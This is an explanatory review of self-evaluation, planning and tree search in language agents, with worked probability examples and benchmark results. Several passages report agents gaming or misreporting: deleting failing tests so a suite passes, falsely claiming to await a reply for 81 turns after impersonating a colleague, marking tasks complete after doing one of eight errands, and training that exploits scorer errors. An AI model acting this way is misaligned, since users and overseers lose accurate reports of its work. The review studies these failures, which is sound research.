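# How reliably language agents plan and evaluate their own steps

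## How a language agent plans, acts and evaluates itself

A language agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads information, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next action. People use these agents to write software, research questions online and handle customer requests. A single job can take hundreds of actions.

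Nobody checks most of those actions as they happen. The model plans the work, judges whether each step succeeded, estimates its progress and decides when the job is done. Researchers call these judgments self-evaluation. Developers also use them as scores to guide a search through possible solutions, or as rewards for training the next version of the model. An error in self-evaluation can therefore end a job too early, misdirect it, or reinforce bad behavior during training.

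### The loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a short example in the documentation for its coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call. The model first calls a tool to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then reads auth.ts and the file that holds its tests, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model's last message contains no tool call, only the text "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

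A step is one action plus any reasoning the model wrote just before it, so this session has five steps and a closing message. The trajectory is the full record of the request, steps and observations.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness keeps feeding tool results back until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have ended the auth.ts session before the edit. But a cap doesn't check whether the bug is gone. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the model's own judgment determines when the work ends.

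### Notation, and what the agent cannot see

Research on agents borrows its notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Write g for the goal and sₜ for the state of the world at step t, meaning every file, process and setting that bears on the task. The agent receives an observation oₜ, writes some reasoning yₜ and takes an action aₜ, after which the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. A run of n steps produces the trajectory

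τ = (g, o₁, y₁, a₁, o₂, y₂, a₂, …, yₙ, aₙ, oₙ₊₁)

which is close to the form in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). Everything up to and including oₜ is the history, hₜ. The policy, π, is the rule that turns a history into a choice: π(yₜ, aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent writes that reasoning and takes that action, given that history. In a language agent the model plays the part of the policy.

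A reward is a number that scores the attempt. Often it is an outcome reward, R(τ), equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it arrives only at the end. Some set-ups add smaller rewards for progress along the way, and the survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, covers both cases with one objective, the expected return:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

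Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the model to increase J. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end and there is no discounting, J is the success rate.

In the auth.ts session, the three failures are an observation, o₂. The three passes at the end are also an observation, not the reward, because the user wants working code and a test suite with a gap can pass while the bug remains.

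Agents rarely see the whole of sₜ. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chess program sees the entire board, but a web agent may see only the tab in focus or the part of a page that fits on the screen. The web agent has to work out the rest from its history. This situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action). The auth.ts agent, for example, opened two files but did not look at other code that depends on auth.ts. It also had to infer what the user would count as a fix from only one sentence.

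A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the session.

Missing information does not explain every error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a job. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs, and the sample has no successful runs for comparison, so the exact shares are uncertain. They are still large enough to suggest that agents often have the evidence and misjudge it.

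### Four points at which the agent judges itself

An agent can judge its plan before carrying it out. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool for writing and updating a plan. For auth.ts, the plan might be to run the tests, find the cause, edit the code and run the tests again. The agent has no results to inspect yet, so it has to predict whether the plan will work.

A language agent can judge a single step before taking it or just after. Some evidence, such as an error message, comes back immediately. But a step can run without an error and still be wrong. For example, if a coding agent deleted the failing tests, the rest of the test suite would pass.

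While working, an agent can judge its progress by estimating how much of the task remains and whether its current approach is worth continuing. This is hard because, as *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes, the agent cannot observe its progress directly and usually gets no feedback until the end. Wang and colleagues retell a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply, each time falsely believing that the question had reached Turner.

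Finally, the agent can judge the result. At the end of the auth.ts session, the agent reports that all three tests pass, which is a fact in the record, and that the bug is fixed, which it infers from the passing tests. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works", which the user then checks.

All four judgments can be expressed as probabilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines this probability as P(agent succeeds on the task | I), where I is the information available at the time of the estimate. Before the work starts, I is the bug report and the existing code. It includes the partial trajectory midway through the work and the finished patch afterwards. In the paper's experiments, a separate copy of the model, with its own instructions, makes the estimate. Self-evaluation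 here includes both a model reviewing its work within one conversation and a fresh copy reading that work without the earlier conversation.

### What people use the judgments for

The agent may use its own criticism to revise the plan or the code. The criticism then has to locate the fault, which a score alone cannot do. False alarms are harmful because the agent may change something that worked.

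An agent may also produce several plans, next steps or patches, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the agent would keep the same candidate even if every score were 30 points too high.

Developers train an agent on judgments by treating the score as a reward and adjusting the agent's model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model that supplies such scores for each step is called a process reward model. During training, the agent can learn to exploit any consistent error in the scoring.

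The remaining use is to decide whether to carry on, stop, ask the user, or hand the work to a person. Kaddour and colleagues suggest stopping runs early when they are likely to fail, and sending low-scoring patches to human reviewers while accepting high-scoring ones automatically. For such decisions, the level of the score matters. A company that weighs a 90% chance of success against the cost of a wrong refund needs runs scored at 90% to succeed about 90% of the time.

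### What "reliable" means

Because these uses make different demands, no single figure can express how reliable self-evaluation is. Four properties need separate measurement.

The first is a low rate of false acceptance, which is the share of wrong steps, plans or results that a judge accepts as right. If an agent produces 300 wrong patches and approves 60 of them, the rate is 20%. A sound verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a rate of zero under its stated rules. A judge that rejects everything also has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of right items that the judge accepts.

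Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them all leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) stresses. When an agent is tested on a mixed set of tasks, a score can reach a high AUROC just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, and such a score doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

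Calibration asks whether stated probabilities match actual success rates. The common measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts cases into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its success rate:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all cases in the bin) × |success rate − mean confidence|

Zero is perfect.

The fourth property is staying accurate under optimisation. Researchers usually measure the other three on a fixed set of results. When an agent searches or trains for high scores, its results shift towards whatever the judge scores highly, including mistakes the judge misses. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the judge accepts mistakes in results selected this way.

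#### A calibrated score that tells nothing apart

Suppose an agent attempts ten bug fixes and six succeed. Score A gives every fix a 0.6 probability of success. All ten cases fall in one bin, where mean confidence and success rate are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. But every success ties with every failure, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help identify which four fixes to reopen. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point with the same figure of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a system can push its ECE toward zero by always predicting the overall accuracy.

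Score B gives each of the six good fixes 0.95 and each of the four bad ones 0.85. Its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.9 separates the good fixes from the bad ones perfectly. But its probabilities are very poorly calibrated, because fixes with a stated 85% chance of success fail every time. With separate bins for the two values, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The Brier score averages the squared gap between probability and outcome, so it depends on both ranking and calibration. It is 0.24 for score A and 0.29 for score B. Lower is better, so score A does better on this measure even though it cannot pick out a single bad fix.

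Even a well-calibrated model must withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors if it can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. The simulation covers single questions, but an agent that hands doubtful work to people faces the same trade-off.

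Calibration and discrimination also improve at different speeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files.

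### Two worked examples

#### Many steps, and a checker that repairs some of them

If a task requires 20 correct steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.98, with independent errors, it completes the task with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. An error rate of 2% per step therefore means the agent fails about a third of such tasks.

If a checker catches and repairs 60% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 0.992²⁰, about 0.85. The effect grows with the length of the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to show how long a task can be for a given success rate. For a 50% chance of finishing, the length is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That gives 34 steps without the checker and 86 with it.

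The calculation assumes that the checker never damages a right step. If it also turns 1% of right steps into wrong ones, the error rate rises back to about 1.8% and the chance of finishing drops to 70%, which removes most of the gain. Treating errors at different steps as independent is also a simplification. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that two open models did the same opening steps less accurately when the task required twice as many steps.

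#### Accepting and rejecting finished work

Take an agent that is right 70% of the time, with a checker that accepts 95% of right results. How far anyone can trust an accepted result then depends on how many wrong ones the checker lets through. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| Share of wrong results accepted | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
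| 60% | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| 20% | 665 | 60 | 92% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the agent's unaided accuracy from precision and call the difference verifier gain. The gain is 9 percentage points with the lenient checker and 22 with the strict one, although both treat right results identically.

If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, its accuracy in theory settles at the checker's precision. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairings of small open models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The measured gains matched the formula more closely at ten attempts than at three.

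That result describes averages, and retrying can make accepted results less reliable when some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. In an extreme case, the 70% comes from an agent that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three. The strict checker accepts each wrong attempt with probability 0.2, so over ten independent attempts at a task the agent can't solve, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Accepted results are now right only about 72% of the time, down from 92%, because the checker's false acceptance rate is unchanged but the agent has more chances to get a mistake past it.

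## Choosing the next step: step-by-step reasoning and tree search

An agent that retries a whole task judges its work once per attempt. It can also judge earlier, when choosing its next step. It may reason about one step at a time, write a whole plan and then carry it out, or search a tree of possible steps. These methods differ in how many options the agent compares and how much they rely on the model's evaluation of unfinished work.

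### One step at a time

The auth.ts session follows a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced, in which the model can write free text between actions. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all texts, a ReAct agent picks from A ∪ L. A text, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and only adds to the history on which the next choice depends. In a household task, for example, the model may write that the mug is now clean and has to go on the shelf. Otherwise, the agent repeats the same loop of actions and observations as in the auth.ts session until the model ends the task or reaches a step limit.

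This loop doesn't require the model to compare several actions or work out where each one leads, though the model may do so in a thought.

The original tests used PaLM-540B, a Google model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of 134 games, and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%. In a simulated web shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% without thoughts and 60% for expert shoppers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%). When Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. These included a failure peculiar to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

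*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the reason for the gains. It traced ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test task. Small changes to those examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, worsened the results. The 2022 scores are therefore weak evidence that written thoughts improve planning, even though the ReAct loop became standard.

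### A whole plan first

In plan-then-execute designs, a planner reads the goal and writes a list of sub-goals. An executor then runs a loop like ReAct's until the first sub-goal is done, and moves to the next. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The planner writes one step for going to the Contributors section and another for identifying and following the top contributor. The executor turns each step into clicks. This way, a single model doesn't have to keep track of the strategy while also finding the right button.

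But the planner writes its list before it has seen most of the pages involved. If the project has no Contributors section in the place given in the plan, the executor can't follow that instruction. Designs from 2026 therefore feed observations back into the plan. In a web agent described in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the planner receives its earlier plans, the actions already taken and the current page. Its instructions require it to explain how the executor should adapt if a page looks different, and what would confirm success. Each revision requires extra model calls, so developers also have to choose how much planning to use.

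Some part of the agent must also decide when a sub-goal is complete. *C-World* (2026) assigns this to the planner, which compares the result of every step with the current sub-goal and marks the sub-goal complete or pending. The same model acts as both planner and actor, so if it wrongly marks a sub-goal complete, the agent moves on before the work is finished. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has the actor check the planner as well. The actor first writes its own interpretation of the current observation, under an instruction not to copy the planner's "merely to agree". If a premise of the sub-goal looks false, the actor reports the evidence and prompts the planner to reconsider. A plan validator, a program that tests plans against formal rules, could do some of this checking more strictly, but few everyday tasks come with such rules.

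### Searching a tree

ReAct and agents with a written plan follow a single path, while a tree search keeps several open. Each node of the tree is a state, meaning the task plus everything done so far, and each branch is a possible next step.

#### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied tree search to puzzles that a model solves entirely in text. In the breadth-first version, the model proposes several next steps from each open state and scores the resulting states. The program keeps the b best states and repeats the process. In the depth-first version, the program follows the most promising step until the puzzle is finished or a state's score falls below a threshold. If the score falls too low, the program abandons that state and everything below it, then backs up to try another branch.

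One of the puzzles was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. After each step, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass, a method known as chain of thought. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one partial solution per step, and 74% when it kept five. When GPT-4 wrote 100 chains of thought per game, at least one was right in only 49% of games. About 60% of the chains went wrong at the first equation.

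This puzzle suits self-evaluation because the model can judge three small numbers by trying a few sums. Crosswords were harder. GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", and such errors led the search to abandon correct boards. When Yao and colleagues turned off this pruning, the search reached the right solution in 4 of 20 crosswords, including 3 that the pruned search had not solved within its limit of 100 steps. But the rule for choosing a final board selected the right solution in only one of those 4, so the search without pruning produced one correct final answer, compared with four with pruning.

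#### Language Agent Tree Search

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended tree search from puzzles to agents that use tools. Its method, LATS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go, and repeats a cycle with four main parts.

**Selection.** The program starts at the root of the tree and moves down, at each level taking the child state s with the highest value of

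UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is larger for states with a high estimated value, and the second is larger for states the search has rarely visited. The constant w sets the weight of the second term.

**Expansion.** At the end of that path, the model proposes several actions (five in most of the experiments). The agent carries out each one, and the resulting observations become new states in the tree.

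**Evaluation.** Each new state needs a value before anyone knows how the attempt will end. LATS computes it as

V(s) = λ LM(s) + (1 − λ) SC(s)

where LM(s) is a score that the model gives the trajectory so far, and SC(s) is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Both terms come from the model itself, though developers can use a process reward model instead.

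**Backup.** The search continues from the most promising new state until the attempt ends with a reward r. It then updates every state on the path to the running average

V_new = (V_old × (N − 1) + r) / N

so that a good or bad ending changes the value of the early steps that led there. After a failure, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which it can read in later attempts.

With GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 32% for a single ReAct attempt and 38% for the best of 50. Without the model's scores for unfinished attempts, LATS fell to 37%, so nearly all of its advantage over repeated ReAct depended on those scores. The environment also helped the agent by telling it whether each finished answer was correct. An agent answering a real user would have to judge its finished answers itself.

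### How one overrated state misleads the search

Suppose the tests in auth.ts fail because of a bug in another file. The agent has two possible first steps. Branch A rewrites a condition in auth.ts and can never fix the bug. Branch B opens the other file and leads to the fix. The model rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. Assume that the search has no outcome to learn from, that every visit to a branch returns the same score, and that w is 1. After visiting each branch once, the program applies the selection formula:

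| Branch | Model's score | Leads to a fix | Visits out of 10 | Visits out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | No | 7 | 39 |
| B | 0.5 | Yes | 3 | 11 |

The formula still sends some visits to B. After ten visits, A's total is 0.8 + √(ln 10 / 7) = 1.37 and B's is 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 3) = 1.38, so the next visit goes to B. But the agent finally takes the branch with the highest value or the most visits, and A has both. More visits won't help, because the formula's second term measures how rarely the search has visited a state and doesn't correct for a scorer that is wrong in the same way every time.

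A single real result can correct this. If the agent follows A to the end, runs the tests and receives a reward of 0, the backup formula lowers A's value to (0.8 × 1 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. This is below B's 0.5, so the search then switches to B.

### Greedy choices and look-ahead

Two branches are also the core of a proof by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, one that always takes the action with the best immediate score:

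π(s) = the action a that maximises û(s, a)

The score û measures how plausible an action looks now and need not reflect what happens later. If it ranks action a above action b, one can build an environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads, one step later, to a reward of M. The greedy agent gets 0, and since M can be any size, its loss has no upper limit. Beam search, which keeps the B partial paths with the highest total scores, also fails if the environment has B + 1 high-scoring dead ends. An agent that simulates one step beyond each action finds the reward and chooses b.

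An agent that looks only k steps ahead can miss rewards just beyond that range. In the worst case, it misses ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards in a task of H steps, or five in a 21-step task with a three-step look-ahead.

In the proof, the environment is chosen after the scores are fixed, so the result describes a worst case. If û equalled the best total reward obtainable after each action, the greedy choice would be optimal. A model that thinks through the consequences before it acts may come close to that, but whether real models do has to be tested experimentally.

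Wang and colleagues ran their experiment on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts whose links join, for example, a film to its director. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows links to the answer. For every question, the researchers supplied a piece of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They also marked first steps as traps if they scored well immediately but made the answer unreachable or much further away.

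| Method | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reaches the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first column partly follows from the definition, since a step counts as a trap only if its immediate score is high, and a greedy agent looks for high scores. The researchers got better evidence by forcing a correct first step. The methods they compared then performed equally well, so most of the difference between them came from the first choice.

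FLARE, in the last row of the table, is the proposed remedy. Before each real step, it runs 16 simulations up to three steps deep. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole. The program then rates each possible first action by the average score of the paths that start with it, as in LATS. The agent takes only the best-rated action, then plans again from the resulting state. Averaged over four models and two agent designs, accuracy rose from 59.8% with greedy choices to 71.8% with FLARE on ComplexWebQuestions, and from 78.2% to 89.9% on the easier WebQSP. On ComplexWebQuestions, the small Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE matched the much stronger GPT-4o choosing greedily under one agent design (58.1% against 58.2%) and beat it under the other (73.9% against 68.6%).

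The title's claim is broader than these results support. All four models date from 2024. And in ALFWorld, where Wang and colleagues tested each method on 200 tasks, FLARE raised ReAct's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to reason reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task. Training on final outcomes can evidently teach a model to consider later consequences when it chooses a step. On the knowledge graphs, the failures that remained under FLARE were mostly of a different kind, with the agent looping or stopping before it had an answer.

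### A planner, a simulator and a critic

In a knowledge graph, FLARE can look up where any step leads. An agent that is planning calls to a bank or a calendar has no such map. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, fill the gap by having a language model guess. One model plays three roles inside a Monte Carlo tree search:

1. The program selects a promising partial plan with the UCT formula.
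2. The Planner adds one tool call.
3. The Simulator writes a plausible one-line result for that call.
4. The Critic reads the extended plan and rates its chance of success between 0 and 1.
5. The program combines that rating, ρ, with a basic check that the call is valid, R_base, into the reward R = αR_base + (1 − α)ρ, and backs it up the tree.

The researchers set α to 0.5 and ran 50 rounds for each plan, so one plan can take up to 150 model calls.

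Zhang and colleagues tested SPIRAL on two collections of tool-use requests, one about daily errands and the other about chains of machine-learning tools from the Hugging Face library. With Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy on the errands rose from 58% for a single chain of thought to 83% for SPIRAL. To compare search methods, they gave each one the problems that a chain of thought had failed to solve. Overall accuracy on the errands was then 83.6% with SPIRAL and 67.4% with LATS. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 99.7% and 96.5%, so SPIRAL's advantage depends heavily on the model.

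Removing parts of the system shows where the gains come from. These figures are for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Version | Daily errands | Machine-learning tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPIRAL | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| No Simulator | 92.9% | 69.5% |
| Same reward for every step | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, 50 rounds | 86.3% | 89.4% |

The Simulator matters most for the machine-learning tools, because each tool takes the previous tool's output as its input. Without a made-up file name from the Simulator, the next tool has no input. With Llama 4 Maverick on the errands, every reduced version scored within about four points of the full system, which is no more than the variation between runs.

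This search uses no real outcomes, so it has the same weakness as the two-branch example. A user asked SPIRAL to play the film "example.mp4", but the Planner wrote "movie.mp4". The Simulator predicted that playback would succeed, and the Critic gave the plan a high score. Another request contained eight errands, but SPIRAL's plan completed only one, installing Photoshop, before marking the task complete. Among 20 failures the researchers examined, the most common fault was choosing a similar but wrong tool (7 cases), followed by putting steps in the wrong order (6 cases).

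Even a plan that counts as a success can contain invented evidence. When asked for the colour of a car in a photograph, SPIRAL produced a plan that ends by stating that the car is red. During the search, the Simulator supplies the tool results, and its instructions give "red sports car" as an example of a plausible result. The sequence of calls may be sound, but the colour is a guess until a real tool has examined the picture.

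### Undoing actions or predicting them

To compare two branches, an agent must either try both, going back in between, or predict where each leads. Going back is easy in a text puzzle, because the program can give the model an earlier version of the text. A coding agent can often restore its files from a copy. But an agent cannot undo sending an email or placing an order. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as a limitation of LATS.

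An agent can undo some actions on a website but not others. Early tree searches for the web returned to a previous page by resetting the whole site and replaying every action from the start. Going back from the tenth step to the ninth would take a reset and nine actions, and the site might respond differently the second time. *WebOperator* (2025) instead replays the actions in a second browser tab and checks the result against a saved snapshot, so a failed return leaves the agent's main tab unchanged. This works for temporary changes such as a search filter, but it offers no protection if the replay submits an order again, because both tabs connect to the same shop.

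An agent can instead use a world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends consulting one before risky clicks and before tool calls that change data the agent can't see. World models now cover much of what agents do. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, simulates seven kinds of environment, from command lines to graphical interfaces. When the agent issues a command, the model predicts the text that a real terminal would print, according to *False Prophets* (2026). *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) lets an agent draft a series of tool calls, read simulated results and revise the draft before it runs anything.

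A survey of this work, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), distinguishes between simulators, which generate possible futures for the agent to choose from, and verifiers, which screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. It notes that a shallow look-ahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while the computation needed for a deep search grows exponentially. Prediction errors also compound, as an agent's own errors do. If each prediction is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a three-step forecast is entirely right 73% of the time and a ten-step forecast only 35%. This supports FLARE's approach of looking a few steps ahead, taking one real step and planning again from what the agent then observes.

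An agent also has to use the forecasts well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a world model that they could consult at any time. In the paper's example, an agent trapped in a room can break down a reinforced door or crawl through an air vent, and can't undo either choice. It simulates both, learns that the vent works, and escapes. But the paper's overall finding, as stated in its title, is that current agents fail to take advantage of this kind of help.

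## How much to plan, explore and think before acting

Looking ahead takes time and computation, and not every step justifies it. In the auth.ts session, the agent would gain little from a long plan before running the tests, because the results help narrow down the cause. After a failed edit, though, a new plan might prevent several more. At each step, an agent can follow its current plan, write a new one, or gather information, for instance by opening another file. It must also decide how long to reason before it acts.

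### Weighing a new plan against its cost

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the choice as a comparison. If V is the reward the agent can expect from now on, the gain from replanning is

A_plan = E[V(hₜ, new plan) − V(hₜ, old plan)]

where hₜ is the history and the average covers the plans the model might write. The agent should replan when this gain exceeds the cost:

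C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Writing a plan takes computation and delays the agent's next action. The delay matters for a robot but not in a game that waits for the player. Replanning can also cause instability, because an agent that keeps changing course leaves work half finished. Paglieri and colleagues model this instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent replanning therefore does the most harm when the plans are poor.

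An agent can also repair part of a plan and keep the rest. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a rule for this choice from how far the damage spreads. The agent should repair the plan when the damage is below a threshold, and replan or give up when it is above. The threshold is higher when a new plan would take more work to write or would cause more disruption to people or other agents who rely on the old one. When an action fails, the agent has to recheck it and every action that depends on it. If each of a plan's n actions is equally likely to fail, the agent rechecks 1 + R/n actions on average, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through others. For ten actions in a single chain, R is 45 and the average is 5.5. For two separate chains of five, R is 20 and the average is 3.

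The same model includes a value for gathering information. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If a cancelled flight nearly always ruins the whole itinerary, a travel agent program should replan without measuring the damage first.

Tewari also concludes that if replanning uses no resources, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it. But Tewari assumes in the main model that a successful new plan is the best one available. A language model's new plan may be worse than its old one, so replanning can do harm even when it uses no resources and nobody else depends on the old plan. Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the rule on agents.

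### Planning too often or too rarely

To measure the effect of planning frequency, Paglieri and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 100 random seeds per setting. The model received no extra training.

| How often the agent planned | Score | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

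Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and scored barely better than no planning. A possible reason comes from a second test, in which the agent had to find a target in a network while seeing only nearby nodes. When it planned at every step, it returned to the node it had just left more often than under any other planning schedule, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent keep changing direction. The agent also went back and forth a lot when it never planned.

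The best planning frequency varied with the model and the task. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network search when it planned about once, at the start, or not at all. In Crafter, it lost points when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning. That part of the loss came from a formatting error, so it is weak evidence about planning itself.

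*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole job in advance and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used fewer tokens. Delay is a bigger concern for robots. According to *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), replanning gets slower as the record of observations and failures grows. The paper proposes a controller that decides whether to call the planner and sets a token limit and a deadline for each call.

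### Reasoning in place of acting

An agent may also spend too long reasoning about what a test would show when it could simply run the test. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It took three forms:

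- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps extending its plans and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the first result.
- **Premature disengagement:** it ends the task because it predicts an outcome that it has not checked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored roughly 4,000 trajectories from 0 to 10 for these patterns of overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 trajectories. Each extra point of overthinking was associated with a resolution rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 points lower among other models.

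This correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may plan more. The interface also mattered, as OpenAI's o1 resolved 47.7% of issues rather than 29.1% when it could call tools through its built-in format, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

Overthinking in this sense does not mean using more tokens. At low reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score than at high effort (2.77 against 2.43) and resolved fewer issues (21.0% against 29.1%). But making two low-effort attempts at each issue and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score resolved 27.3% of issues for a total of $800, compared with $1,400 for a single high-effort attempt at each.

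Newer models let users set the reasoning effort directly. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At the higher setting, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Each task ran only once per setting. In a follow-up with four runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The results therefore give little reason to think that extra reasoning makes current models worse at particular tasks.

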